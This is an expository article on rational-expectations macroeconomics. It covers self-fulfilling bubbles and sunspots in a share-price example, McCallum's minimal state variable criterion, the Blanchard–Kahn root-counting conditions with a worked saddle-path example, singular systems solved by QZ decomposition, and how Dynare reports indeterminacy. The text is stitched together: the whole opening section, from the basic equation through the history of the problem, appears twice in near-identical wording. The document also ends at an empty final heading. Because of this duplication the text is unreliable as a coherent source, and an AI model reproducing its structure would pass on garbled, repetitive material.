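# Excluding bubble and sunspot forecasts: minimal state variable and determinacy criteria

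## How a forecast can be self-consistent and still arbitrary

Many economic quantities depend today on what people expect them to be tomorrow. Buyers pay more for a share that they expect to sell at a higher price, and shops raise their prices sooner when they expect inflation. A widely believed forecast therefore changes the quantity it predicts, so more than one forecast may come true. Some of these forecasts rest on dividends, technology, policy and other things that would matter whatever people believed, while others rest only on the belief itself. Macroeconomists call the second kind bubbles or sunspots, depending on their form, and normally exclude them, mainly with two rules. They keep the solution that uses the fewest variables (the minimal state variable criterion), and they check that a model has exactly one solution that does not explode (the determinacy conditions).

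### The equation

y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + x(t)

Here y(t) is the outcome in period t, such as a price, and E[y(t+1)] is what people in period t expect the next outcome to be. The number a measures how strongly that expectation affects y(t). The last term, x(t), is the fundamental. Fundamentals are variables that enter a model's equations directly, not only because people expect them to matter.

To solve the equation, an economist must say how people form expectations. Until the 1970s, most models assumed that people extrapolate from the recent past. Since then, the usual assumption has been rational expectations, which means that people's forecasts equal the model's own conditional expectations. Believing these forecasts makes them correct on average. In the lecture notes *Solving Models with Rational Expectations*, Whelan (2025) concedes that this is a strong assumption, since nobody knows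 how the whole economy works. The case for it is that under any other assumption, the people in the model would make systematic mistakes.

Rational people can apply the equation to next period as well as to this one. Next period's outcome will depend on the fundamental then and on the outcome expected for the period after. Substituting that in, and repeating the step N times, gives

y(t) = x(t) + a·E[x(t+1)] + a²·E[x(t+2)] + … + aᴺ·E[y(t+N)]

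where the dots stand for further expected fundamentals, up to period t+N−1. When a lies between 0 and 1 the weights shrink, and economists usually assume that the final term shrinks to nothing as N grows. That leaves the fundamental solution, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of present and expected future fundamentals and of nothing else. Nothing in the equation itself forces the last term to vanish, though, and the trouble starts there.

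### A share worth 100 that can sell for 110

Suppose a share pays a dividend of 5 every year for ever, and a safe alternative pays 5% interest. An investor who cares only about the average return will pay

P(t) = (5 + E[P(t+1)]) / 1.05

which is the same equation with a = 1/1.05, about 0.952, and x = 5/1.05, about 4.76. The sum of discounted dividends comes to 5/0.05 = 100. If everyone expects the share to sell for 100 next year, it is worth (5 + 100)/1.05 = 100 today, and the expectation holds.

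Suppose everyone expects the asset to sell for 110.50 next year. Then it is worth (5 + 110.50)/1.05 = 110 today. A buyer at 110 collects the dividend of 5 and a gain of 0.50, together exactly 5% of 110, so nobody has overpaid or wants to sell. The year after, the price must be about 111.03, because the extra 10 above the dividend value of 100 has to grow by 5% a year to give buyers their 5% return. Buyers get that growth as long as they keep expecting it. The same arithmetic works for an extra 1 or an extra 50.

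The extra 10 is a bubble, a component added to the part of a solution that fundamentals explain and sustained by the expectation that it will continue. The bubble b(t) must satisfy b(t) = a·E[b(t+1)], which is the original equation without the fundamental. In the long sum above, the final term contains the bubble. This term never shrinks, because the discounted value of the expected bubble is still 10 however many years an investor looks ahead.

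The equation restricts only the average of next year's bubble, so it allows a bubble that everyone knows will burst, which may seem more plausible than a price that everyone expects to climb forever. Suppose the bubble survives each year with probability 0.9 and otherwise vanishes. To grow by 5% on average, it must grow by about 16.7% in the years when it survives (1.05/0.9 ≈ 1.167). From 110, the price either rises to 111.67 or falls back to 100, and the probability-weighted average is again 110.50.

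| Year | Fundamental price | Price with the steady bubble | Price with the fragile bubble, if it survives | Chance that it has survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110.00 | 110.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 110.50 | 111.67 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 111.03 | 113.61 | 81% |
| 10 | 100 | 116.29 | 146.72 | 35% |
| 20 | 100 | 126.53 | 318.24 | 12% |

Holders of the fragile bubble earn more than 5% while it lasts, which compensates them for the risk of a crash. The bubble lasts ten years on average, and Whelan points out that a new one can start after it ends. The survival probability doesn't have to be constant. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports a suggestion by Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson that it might depend on the bubble's age, on how far the price has strayed from its fundamental value, or on economic news. In that last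 version, real news moves the price partly through a channel unrelated to dividends, which makes it harder to define what counts as "fundamental".

### Where the arbitrariness gets in

The share price does not have to start at 100, because past events do not fix it. It is a jump variable, which means it can move at once when expectations change. A firm's stock of machines, by contrast, equals last year's stock, less wear and tear, plus whatever the firm has since installed. If everyone came to believe that a firm with 100 machines owned 110, it would still own 100. Economists call a variable predetermined when the past has already fixed its current value. *Predetermined and Non-Predetermined Variables in Rational Expectations Models* (Buiter, 1983) rejected two earlier definitions because they could misclassify variables, and proposed that a variable is non-predetermined exactly when its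 present value depends on what people now anticipate. Beliefs can be self-fulfilling only if the model has at least one non-predetermined variable.

A solution in usable form is a rule for computing today's outcome from variables known today. The variables the rule uses are its state variables. The lecture slides *Solving Linear Rational Expectations Models* give the standard list, which consists of the predetermined variables, which reflect the past, and the driving variables, which reflect the fundamentals. With a constant dividend, the fundamental rule for the share needs no state variable, since the price is always 100. If dividends vary around 5, and on average half of any year's deviation carries over into the next, the price is 100 plus about 1.82 times the current deviation, so the dividend is a state variable.

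Forecasting the 110 path requires a variable that isn't in the pricing equation, such as last year's price or the number of years since the bubble began. McCallum (1981), in *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models*, calls such variables extraneous, because they enter a solution only because people expect them to. The bubble forecast is correct on average and every investor behaves sensibly, but the forecast is arbitrary because nothing in the model favors a bubble of 10 over one of 0 or 50.

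### When the arbitrary solutions do not explode

A ban on explosive paths would exclude every arbitrary forecast in the share example, but not all arbitrary forecasts grow without limit. In that example, even the fragile bubble, which usually bursts early, grows by 5% a year on average.

Change the number a to 1.25, however, and set the fundamental x to zero. The fundamental solution is then y = 0 in every period. But y(t) = 1.25·E[y(t+1)] also means that E[y(t+1)] = 0.8·y(t), and any process with that property will do:

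y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + e(t+1)

where e is any noise that nobody can predict, with an average of zero. If y is 10 today, people expect 8 next period, and since 1.25 times 8 is 10, today's value is justified. The expected path runs 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on towards zero. New shocks keep arriving, but each one fades, and with noise of constant variance the variance of y settles at about 2.8 times that of the noise. Whelan describes the result as indeterminate: even someone who knew the full path of the fundamental could not say what y would do.

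The noise can be a coin toss, with heads taken as a sign of good times. When the coin lands heads, people raise their expectation of the next outcome by 0.8, today's outcome rises by 1 in response, and next period's outcome is then 0.8 higher on average, as they expected. If a were 0.952, people could react to the coin in the same way, but the effect of each toss would grow by 5% a period, so a rule against explosive paths would exclude it. When a is 1.25, the effect fades and the rule excludes nothing. Requiring the final term in the long sum to vanish would still leave only y = 0, but there is no obvious reason to require this of a path that is already fading towards zero. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, accordingly defines a bubble as an extra component on top of market fundamentals and adds that it need not be explosive.

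The coin toss is what economists call a sunspot, a random signal unrelated to fundamentals that moves outcomes only because people expect it to. Shell (2007) explains in *Sunspot Equilibrium* that the name is a spoof on William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who seriously tried to explain business cycles by the activity of the sun. If solar activity changed harvests, it would count as a fundamental in the sense used here, not as a sunspot.

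*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) shows that sunspots can affect consumption even in an economy that explicitly models fully rational consumers. These consumers all agree on the probability of a sunspot, and their tastes and possessions are the same whether or not one appears. If everyone could trade in advance on the outcome, the sunspot would have no effect on who consumes what. But some consumers are born only after it is known whether a sunspot has appeared, so they cannot insure against it. With this restriction, which holds in any real economy, there are equilibria in which the sunspot changes who consumes what, although there is also always an equilibrium in which it does not.

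Bank runs are the most familiar candidate. Depositors run when they expect others to run, because a bank that could pay everyone over time cannot pay them all at once. Shell notes that people who knew a run was certain would never have deposited their money. But if a sunspot, a meaningless signal, triggers the run and is rare enough, depositing is still worthwhile and runs still happen.

### Who noticed, and what it means for a public forecaster

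Economists noticed the problem in the 1970s, soon after they began putting rational expectations into dynamic models. Shiller (1975), in *Rational Expectations and the Dynamic Structure of Macroeconomic Models*, observed that authors rarely mentioned the condition they used to exclude explosive paths. He also observed that the condition was a strong one, because if the public somehow came to believe that a variable would explode, it would. Fischer Black had reached a similar result for inflation a year earlier. In his model, even if the central bank held the money supply constant, every possible starting price level had a self-consistent path leading from it.

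Economic theory gives some grounds for ruling out explosive paths. Under some conditions, people who plan over an infinite horizon will not hold an asset whose value grows forever without their spending any of it. Taylor (1977), in *Conditions for Unique Solutions in Stochastic Macroeconomic Models with Rational Expectations*, found a case that is harder to rule out, a model in which many different price processes all have finite variance. In McCallum's restatement, the outcome depends on a single parameter. When it lies between −2 and 0, the price level can depend on its own past in a way that dies out. At −0.2, the coefficient on the past price level is 0.8, as in the example above.

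Some economists thought this was a fatal flaw in rational expectations. McCallum disagreed, and I think he was right in the narrow sense at issue, because the older rules of thumb do worse.

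## How a forecast can be self-consistent and still arbitrary

Many economic quantities depend on what people expect them to be in the future. Buyers pay more for a share they expect to sell at a higher price, and shops raise their prices sooner when they expect inflation. A widely believed forecast of such a quantity therefore changes it, so more than one forecast may come true. Some of these forecasts rest on things that would matter whatever anybody believed, such as dividends, technology and policy, while others rest on belief alone. Macroeconomists call the latter bubbles or sunspots, depending on their form, and normally exclude them, mainly with two rules. Under the minimal state variable criterion, they keep the solution that uses the fewest variables. Under the determinacy conditions, they check that a model has exactly one solution that does not explode.

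### The equation

y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + x(t)

Here y(t) is the outcome in period t, such as a price, and E[y(t+1)] is what people in period t expect the next outcome to be. The number a measures how strongly that expectation affects the current outcome. The last term, x(t), is the fundamental. Fundamentals are variables that enter a model's equations directly, not only because people expect them to matter.

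To solve the equation, an economist must specify how people form expectations. Until the 1970s, most models had people extrapolate from the recent past. Since then, the usual assumption has been rational expectations, which means that people's forecasts equal the model's conditional expectations. If people act on these forecasts, the forecasts turn out correct on average. Whelan (2025) concedes in the lecture notes *Solving Models with Rational Expectations* that this is a strong assumption, since nobody knows how the whole economy works. The case for it is that under any other assumption, people in the model make systematic mistakes.

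Rational people can apply the equation to next period as well as to this one. Next period's outcome will depend on the fundamental then and on what people expect for the period after. Substituting that in, and repeating the step, gives

y(t) = x(t) + a·E[x(t+1)] + a²·E[x(t+2)] + … + aᴺ·E[y(t+N)]

where the dots stand for further expected fundamentals, up to period t+N−1. When a lies between 0 and 1 the weights shrink, and economists usually assume that the final term shrinks to nothing as N grows. That leaves the fundamental solution, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of present and expected future fundamentals. Nothing in the equation itself forces the last term to vanish, though, and the trouble starts there.

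### A share worth 100 that can sell for 110

Suppose a share pays a dividend of 5 every year for ever, and a safe alternative pays 5% interest. An investor who cares only about the average return will pay

P(t) = (5 + E[P(t+1)]) / 1.05

which is the same equation with a = 1/1.05, about 0.952, and x = 5/1.05, about 4.76. The sum of discounted dividends comes to 5/0.05 = 100. If everyone expects the share to sell for 100 next year, it is worth (5 + 100)/1.05 = 100 today, and the expectation holds.

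Now suppose everyone expects it to sell for 110.50 next year. Then it is worth (5 + 110.50)/1.05 = 110 today. A buyer at 110 collects the dividend of 5 and a gain of 0.50, a 5% return that matches the safe alternative. The year after, the price must be about 111.03, because the extra 10 pays no dividend and has to yield its 5% through growth. The price will grow this way as long as buyers expect it to. The same arithmetic works for an extra 1 or an extra 50.

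The extra 10 is a bubble, a part of the solution that fundamentals don't explain and that persists because people expect it to continue. A bubble b(t) must satisfy b(t) = a·E[b(t+1)], which is the original equation without the fundamental. The bubble appears in the final term of the long sum above. However many years an investor looks ahead, the discounted value of the expected bubble is still 10, so that term never vanishes.

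A bubble that everybody knows will burst may seem more plausible than a price that everybody expects to climb for ever, and it can also satisfy the equation, which restricts only the average of next year's bubble. Suppose the bubble survives each year with probability 0.9 and otherwise vanishes. To grow by 5% on average, it must grow by about 16.7% (a factor of 1.05/0.9) in the years when it survives. From 110, the price goes either to 111.67 or back to 100, and the probability-weighted average is again 110.50.

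| Year | Fundamental price | Price with the steady bubble | Price with the fragile bubble, if it survives | Chance that it has survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110.00 | 110.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 110.50 | 111.67 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 111.03 | 113.61 | 81% |
| 10 | 100 | 116.29 | 146.72 | 35% |
| 20 | 100 | 126.53 | 318.24 | 12% |

Holders of the fragile bubble earn more than 5% while it lasts, which compensates them for the risk of a crash. The bubble lasts ten years on average, and Whelan points out that a new one can start after it ends. The survival probability need not be constant. According to *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, it might depend on the bubble's age, the price's distance from its fundamental value, or economic news. In the last case, economic news moves the price partly through a channel unrelated to dividends, which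 makes "fundamental" harder to define than it first seems.

### Where the arbitrariness gets in

The past does not require the share price to start at 100. The price is a jump variable, which means it can move immediately when expectations change. A firm's stock of machines is predetermined, which means the past has already fixed its current value. The stock equals last year's stock, minus wear and tear, plus whatever the firm has since installed. If everyone came to believe that the firm owned 110 machines, it would still own 100. Buiter (1983), in *Predetermined and Non-Predetermined Variables in Rational Expectations Models*, rejected two earlier definitions because they could misclassify variables. He proposed that a variable is non-predetermined if and only if its current value depends on current expectations, which fits this example. Beliefs can be self-fulfilling only if at least one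 variable is non-predetermined.

A solution can be written as a rule that computes today's outcome from variables known today, called state variables. The lecture slides *Solving Linear Rational Expectations Models* list the standard ones as the predetermined variables, which reflect the past, and the driving variables, which describe the fundamentals. With a constant dividend, the share's fundamental price is always 100, so the rule needs no state variable beyond a constant. If dividends instead vary around 5, with half of any year's deviation carrying over on average into the next, the rule becomes 100 plus about 1.82 times the current deviation, and the dividend is a state variable.

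Forecasting the 110 path also requires a variable that is not in the pricing equation, such as last year's price or the number of years since the bubble began. Such variables enter a solution only because people expect them to, so *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* (McCallum, 1981) calls them extraneous. The bubble forecast is correct on average, and every investor who acts on it behaves sensibly, but it is arbitrary because nothing in the model favours an extra 10 over an extra 0 or 50.

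### When the arbitrary solutions do not explode

Not all arbitrary forecasts involve growth without limit, so a ban on explosive paths would not exclude all of them. It would exclude all those in the share example, where even the fragile bubble, which is sure to burst eventually, grows by 5% a year on average.

Change the number a to 1.25, however, and set the fundamental x to zero. The fundamental solution is then y = 0 in every period. But y(t) = 1.25·E[y(t+1)] also means that E[y(t+1)] = 0.8·y(t), and any process with that property will do:

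y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + e(t+1)

where e is any noise that nobody can predict, with an average of zero. If y is 10 today, people expect 8 next period, and 1.25 times 8 is indeed 10. The expected path runs 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on towards zero. New shocks keep arriving, but each one fades, and with noise of constant variance the variance of y settles at about 2.8 times that of the noise. Whelan describes the result as indeterminate: even someone who knew the full path of the fundamental could not predict what y would do.

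Suppose a is 1.25 and the noise is a coin toss, with heads taken to mean good times. When the coin lands heads, people raise their expectation of the next outcome by 0.8. Today's outcome rises by 1 in response, and next period's outcome is then 0.8 higher on average, as they expected. The effect of each toss fades over time, so a ban on explosive paths excludes nothing. If a were 0.952, people could react to the coin in the same way, but the effect of each toss would grow by 5% a period and the ban would exclude it. With a at 1.25, one could still require the final term in the long sum to vanish, which would leave only y = 0, but it is hard to see why anyone should require that of a path that is already fading. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, accordingly treats a bubble as any extra component on top of market fundamentals,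 explosive or not.

The coin toss is what economists call a sunspot, a random signal unrelated to fundamentals that affects outcomes only because people expect it to. *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007) explains that the name is a spoof on William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who seriously tried to explain business cycles by the activity of the sun. If solar activity changed harvests, it would count as a fundamental, not as a sunspot in this sense.

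*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) shows that this arbitrariness can arise in a model with fully rational consumers as well as in a bare equation. The consumers in its small economy all agree on the chance of a sunspot, and their tastes and possessions are the same whether or not one appears. If everyone could trade in advance on the outcome, the sunspot would not affect who consumes what. But some consumers are born too late to insure themselves against it. With that one restriction, there is still always an equilibrium in which the sunspot has no effect, but there can also be equilibria in which it changes who consumes what.

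Bank runs are the most familiar candidate. Depositors run when they expect others to run, and a bank that could have paid everyone over time cannot pay them all at once. Shell notes that people who knew for certain that a run was coming would never have deposited their money. But if a sunspot, meaning some irrelevant signal, triggers the run and is rare enough, depositing is still worthwhile even though runs sometimes happen.

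### Who noticed, and what it means for a public forecaster

The problem surfaced in the 1970s, when economists began using rational expectations in dynamic models. Shiller (1975), in *Rational Expectations and the Dynamic Structure of Macroeconomic Models*, observed that authors rarely mentioned the condition they used to exclude explosive paths. He noted that the condition was a strong one, because if the public somehow came to believe that a variable would explode, it would. Fischer Black had reached a similar result for inflation a year earlier. In his model, as McCallum recounts, every possible starting price level had a self-consistent path leading from it, even if the money supply stayed constant.

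Taylor (1977), in *Conditions for Unique Solutions in Stochastic Macroeconomic Models with Rational Expectations*, found a more awkward case, a model in which many different price processes all have finite variance. In McCallum's restatement, this happens when one parameter lies between −2 and 0, because the price level can then depend on its own past with an effect that fades over time. When the parameter is −0.2, the coefficient on the past is 0.8, as in the example above.

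Some economists thought this problem was nearly fatal to rational expectations. McCallum disagreed, and the algebra supports him on this point. Under rational expectations, a superfluous trend must grow at one exact rate, which is 5% a year in the share example. The older extrapolative rules allow a range of rates, so dropping rational expectations in their favor increases the number of arbitrary solutions.

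Taylor also pointed out that in a model like his, an arbitrary random quantity can become a leading indicator of prices, and so influence them, if it gets enough publicity. A published forecast is an obvious candidate. If a is again 1.25 and everyone believes a single forecaster, who announces 8 for next period, today's outcome is 10. Next period the forecaster announces 6.4, and the outcome is 1.25 times 6.4, which is 8, as announced. Announcements of 80, 64 and 51.2 would have produced outcomes of 100, 80 and 64, and the forecaster's record would have been just as perfect, as it would if every announcement had been zero. Scoring forecasts for accuracy therefore cannot distinguish one that rests on fundamentals from one that began as a whim. This applies to an AI system built only to predict as much as to a central bank, provided that people heed it.

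Excluding arbitrary forecasts requires settling four questions in order. The first is how many solutions the model has and how many of them stay bounded. *The Solution of Linear Difference Models under Rational Expectations* (Blanchard and Kahn, 1980) supplied a method for answering this by counting roots. The second is which solution is the fundamental one. This is easy when the answer is a price of 100 or a row of zeros, and harder when last period's outcome belongs in the equations in its own right. McCallum's minimal state variable criterion, published in 1983, is meant to pick out a single solution in either case. The third is whether the fundamental solution is the only one left, since at a = 1.25 nothing stops people from settling on another. The fourth is whether excluding the other forecasts does harm, because a fundamental forecast can still lead people to a worse outcome than one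 of those excluded.

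## Counting the stable solutions: the Blanchard–Kahn conditions

In a one-equation model, whether the arbitrary solutions explode or fade depends on a single number. The models that economists estimate have many equations, and their predetermined and jump variables affect one another. *Measuring Colombia's Informal Output* (2026) uses a thirteen-equation model with eight predetermined variables and five that can jump when news arrives. Inspecting such a model does not reveal how many of its solutions stay bounded, but Blanchard and Kahn reduced the question to a comparison of two whole numbers.

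### The procedure

1. Write the model as a linear system. Most models are nonlinear, so this means finding a steady state (a point where nothing would change without shocks) and replacing each equation with its straight-line approximation there. Every variable then measures a distance from its steady-state value. The system has the form E[Y(t+1)] = W·Y(t), plus terms for outside shocks, where Y is the list of variables and W is a square matrix of coefficients.
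2. Sort the variables into predetermined and jump variables.
3. Find the eigenvalues of W, also known as its roots. Each root belongs to some combination of the variables, and that combination grows or shrinks by the same factor, the root, every period.
4. Count the roots that are larger than 1 in absolute value, and compare that number with the number of jump variables.

If a model has as many explosive roots as jump variables, it normally has exactly one solution that does not explode, and economists call the model determinate. If it has fewer explosive roots than jump variables, it normally has infinitely many stable solutions, and if it has more, it normally has none. Some roots are complex numbers, which make the variables oscillate. A complex root's size is its distance from zero on the complex plane, so economists describe explosive roots as "outside the unit circle".

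The straight-line approximation is good only near the steady state, so the count covers only paths that stay near it. Dynare, a free program many macroeconomists use to solve their models, automates the check. Its manual page *Getting information about the model* describes the check as a tool for local analysis.

### One explosive root for one jump variable

Let k be a firm's stock of machines, which is predetermined, and q the market value of a machine, which can jump. Both measure deviations from the steady state, so k = 10 means ten machines more than normal. Suppose that

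E[k(t+1)] = 0.9·k(t) + 0.2·q(t)

E[q(t+1)] = 0.1·k(t) + 1.3·q(t)

The coefficient 0.2 is positive because firms build more machines when machines are valuable. The 0.1 is positive because each machine earns less when there are many of them, so owners need a larger capital gain to keep holding them. These values were chosen to simplify the arithmetic and are not realistic for a firm. The matrix with rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 1.3) has roots 1.345 and 0.855. There is one explosive root and one jump variable, so there should be a single stable solution.

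To find it, take the combination u = k + 4.45q. The two equations give its expected value next period as

(0.9k + 0.2q) + 4.45·(0.1k + 1.3q) = 1.345k + 5.985q = 1.345·u

So u grows by 34.5% a period unless it starts at zero. The past has already fixed k, but q is free to move, and u is zero only if q = −k/4.45, or about −0.225k. An explosive root thus gives one equation, that its combination of the variables must be zero, which determines the jump variable. The combination for the other root, k − 0.45q, shrinks by 14.5% a period from any starting value, so it gives no equation.

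With k at 10, then, q has to start at about −2.25. Small errors in that starting value matter a great deal later:

| Period | On the saddle path: k, q | Starting from q = −2: k, q | Starting from q = −2.5: k, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, −2.25 | 10, −2 | 10, −2.5 |
| 5 | 4.57, −1.03 | 4.97, −0.03 | 4.16, −2.05 |
| 10 | 2.09, −0.47 | 4.02, 3.89 | 0.11, −4.92 |
| 20 | 0.44, −0.10 | 38.3, 84.2 | −38.2, −86.1 |

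The line q = −0.225k is the saddle path. A marble on a saddle similarly rolls to the middle only if it starts along one line, and otherwise it eventually falls off the side.

The same count applies to the two examples from the previous section. The share price is a jump variable with a root of 1.05, so only one price, 100, avoids an explosion. When a was 1.25, the root was 0.8, so there was one jump variable but no explosive root to determine it. The same rule holds in larger models, so a model with five jump variables needs five explosive roots to supply five equations. When fundamentals vary, the explosive combination must equal a discounted sum of expected future fundamentals instead of zero.

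The condition on u also excludes sunspots. Suppose one extra machine arrives unexpectedly. For u to stay at zero, q must fall at once by 0.225. If q also moved in response to a coin toss, u would no longer be zero and would then grow by 34.5% a period. The unexpected change in q must therefore equal -0.225 times the unexpected change in k, and cannot depend on anything else.

### Too few explosive roots, or too many

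If the 1.3 is changed to 0.7, the roots become 0.973 and 0.627, and neither is explosive. With k starting at 10, q can now start at −2, 0 or 50, and in each case both variables are expected to return to their steady state. People can also react to a coin toss in every period, because the effect of each toss dies away. The model has one more jump variable than explosive roots, so one starting value is free and sunspots can enter in one way. If the difference were two, there would normally be two free starting values and two ways for sunspots to enter.

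Restoring the 1.3 and changing the 0.9 to 1.2 makes the roots 1.4 and 1.1, so k + 2q and k − q must both be zero. With k at 10, the first requires q = −5 and the second requires q = 10. If q starts at −5, the combination with the root of 1.4 disappears, but k − q starts at 15 and grows by 10% a period. The system avoids an explosion only if k starts exactly at its steady state, and the first shock to k would move it away.

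Klein (2000), in *Using the generalized Schur form to solve a multivariate linear rational expectations model*, says that the Blanchard–Kahn condition is very likely to hold in a typical application. If the equations describe one decision-maker solving a standard problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, then after a suitable transformation the roots come in reciprocal pairs. Unless some root has a size of exactly 1, half of the roots are explosive and the condition holds automatically. This is not guaranteed in models where a central bank follows a fixed rule or markets are distorted.

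### When the count is right and the solution still fails

Klein borrows a small example from Robert King and Mark Watson that shows why counting is not enough. In the notation used here, it is k(t+1) = 2k(t) and q(t+1) = 0.5q(t). The model has one explosive root and one jump variable, q. But the explosive combination is k by itself, so no choice of q can stop it. If k starts anywhere other than zero, it doubles every period, going from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, for example, and the model has no stable solution. If k starts at zero, it stays there and q can start anywhere, so the model has infinitely many stable solutions.

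The rank condition excludes such cases by requiring that the equations from the explosive roots can be solved for the jump variables. With one explosive root and one jump variable, q, this only means that q must appear in the explosive combination, as it does in k + 4.45q. With several of each, the matrix of coefficients on the jump variables must be invertible. A matching count is necessary for a unique stable solution, and it is sufficient if the rank condition also holds and no root has a size of exactly 1.

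### Equations with no future in them

Blanchard and Kahn's method starts from a system that gives every variable's expected value next period. Many ordinary equations do not fit. "Output equals consumption plus investment" refers only to the present. If such an equation belongs to the system, the general form is

A·E[Y(t+1)] = B·Y(t) + shocks

and the matrix A has a row of zeros, so nobody can divide through by it. Mathematicians call A singular. According to the lecture slides *Solving Linear Rational Expectations Models*, nearly every linear model that economists write down is singular.

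The slides also discuss a model that Blanchard and Kahn gave as an example their method could not solve. In one version, y(t) equals half of what people expected y(t) to be a period earlier, plus a fundamental x(t). It can be solved by hand in two lines. The earlier expectation of y must equal half of itself plus the earlier expectation of x, so it is twice the earlier expectation of x. Therefore y(t) is x(t) plus what people had expected x(t) to be. The model has a solution, so the difficulty was in the form the method requires. If the expectation of y had a weight of 1 instead of a half, the model itself would be broken, because the expected value of y would cancel out, leaving a restriction on x and none on y.

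King and Watson (1998), in *The solution of singular linear difference systems under rational expectations*, proved that a unique stable solution is guaranteed if a rank condition holds and the determinant of Az − B is non-zero for at least one number z. The second requirement excludes broken models like the one with a weight of 1. The values of z that make this determinant zero are the generalised eigenvalues, which replace the ordinary roots. A singular A produces fewer of them than there are variables, and economists describe the missing ones as infinite and count them as explosive. This makes sense because an infinite root typically comes from an equation, like the one for output, that fixes a variable within the period. Like an explosive root, it therefore pins down something that could otherwise jump.

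Klein's largely practical contribution was to use an algorithm called the QZ decomposition, which rewrites A and B so that both are triangular. The last equation then involves one combination of variables, the one above it involves two, and so on. The ratio of each diagonal entry of B to the matching entry of A is a generalised eigenvalue, which is infinite where A's entry is zero. A second routine sorts the rows to put the stable eigenvalues first. The computer then solves the explosive block forwards, from expected future fundamentals, and the stable block from its past. For a basic business cycle model, this took about a fortieth of a second on a 1990s desktop computer.

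Christopher Sims's paper *Solving Linear Rational Expectations Models*, which has the same title as the slides, also uses the QZ decomposition. His method doesn't need a list of predetermined variables, because the equations themselves determine which variables, or combinations of variables, are predetermined. The unknowns are people's forecast errors. A stable solution exists if those errors can offset every outside shock to the explosive combinations. It is unique if the errors' effect on the explosive combinations also determines their effect on the stable ones. In the example with k and q, the error in q is −0.225 times the shock to k, and both conditions hold.

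### What a solver's message reports

Most economists encounter these conditions in software output. In the current version of Dynare, the file that runs the test, *check.m*, prints the number of explosive roots beside the number of forward-looking (jump) variables. It then prints whether the order condition, which compares the two counts, or the rank condition has failed. Older versions were less clear. In *Eigenvalues larger than 1 in modulus for some forward-looking variables*, a question on Dynare's user forum, Samson had five explosive roots for six forward-looking variables, so the order condition failed. Dynare printed that the rank condition had failed, with indeterminacy mentioned only on the next line.

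When a program reports indeterminacy, the system as entered has fewer explosive roots than jump variables. Often the cause is a mistake in entering the model. The example with k and q has one explosive root and one jump variable, q, so it is determinate. If a user enters k as a jump variable too, the program finds one explosive root for two jump variables and reports indeterminacy. If the user instead enters q as predetermined, the program finds one explosive root for no jump variables and reports that no stable solution exists. Neither mistake changes the coefficients or the roots.

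This mistake is easy to make in Dynare, which treats a variable as predetermined only if it enters with the previous period's date. In another forum question, *Timing issue in the model*, Steve reported eight explosive roots for ten forward-looking variables. The answer was that the dating of a stock such as capital or bonds is usually the cause. Sims's approach doesn't need the separate list, but replacing an expected value with the actual value plus a forecast error loses information if the equation also contains actual future values of other variables. This can produce spurious indeterminacy.

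A root of exactly 1 is hard to classify because the combination that belongs to it neither explodes nor returns to its starting point. Klein assumes that there are no such roots. In the example, changing the 1.3 to 0.8 gives roots of 1 and 0.7. The model is then indeterminate if the root of 1 counts as stable, because nothing determines q, but it has the unique solution q = −k if that root counts as explosive. Dynare's default threshold is 1.000001, so a root of 1 normally counts as stable. But the threshold drops to 0.999999 when a user estimates a model on the assumption that its variables have no permanent drift. The forum thread *Options_.qz_criterium & dynare_estimation_init.m* describes an older version in which the setting could carry over from one run to the next, so the same file could pass the check once and then fail it.

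Economic growth can mislead in a similar way. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, the capital stock has a root of 1.02 that is unrelated to bubbles. Another thread, *Blanchard-Kahn threshold*, advises removing the trend from the model first, so that 1 becomes the right dividing line.

### The assumption behind the count

The equations for k and q allow the path that starts from q = −2. As in the previous section, a forecaster whom everyone believed could announce this path period by period and be right every time, while the value of a machine climbed to 84 above normal by period 20 and kept climbing. To exclude this forecast, an economist has to add the assumption that people never expect an explosive path. Funovits (2020), in *The Dimension of the Set of Causal Solutions of Linear Multivariate Rational Expectations Models*, likewise treats non-explosiveness as a restriction the modeller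 imposes on the solutions.

Okano (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods*, builds a framework around this point. (DSGE models are the standard large models of modern macroeconomics.) He separates three things that solution programs usually combine. The specification is the model's equations. The self-referential operator takes a path that people might expect and returns the path that would follow if they expected it. A self-consistent forecast is a fixed point of this operator, a path that it leaves unchanged. The selection rule picks one fixed point out of many, and in standard practice it is the Blanchard–Kahn rule.

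On this account, the solver's messages describe the selection rule. "Indeterminacy" means that the rule is too coarse to select a single path, and "no stable solution" means that it is too strict to allow any. In the example with roots of 1.4 and 1.1, every starting value of q begins a self-consistent path, and the rule excludes them all.

Okano also explains that different programs agree on the same model to within one part in a hundred million because they apply the same rule to the same matrices. Their agreement is a good check on the arithmetic, but it is not evidence for the rule.

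When the rule leaves many stable solutions, an economist can add a criterion, such as choosing the one with the smallest variance. Among solutions that differ only in their sunspots, this criterion selects the one without sunspots. Alternatively, the economist can add an equation, such as a government budget constraint that determines the price level, but this changes the model. Okano says that neither step shows which solution people would settle on. Showing this would require further assumptions about how they coordinate or learn.

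A selection rule can be implicit in the method used to solve a model. In *How Inductive Bias in Machine Learning Aligns with Optimality in Economic Dynamics*, Ebrahimi Kahou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks and a related method, kernel regression, to satisfy a model's equations at 31 dates. They imposed no condition on the distant future, so infinitely many solutions would have fitted, but the trained models came close to the stable one. Training tends to find the flattest function that fits, and explosive paths are steep. In the share example, the flattest path is a constant price of 100. This bias helps only when the unwanted solutions explode. If every path fades, as in the example with 0.7, there is no obvious reason for the flattest path to be the one based on fundamentals.

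### When economics supports the assumption

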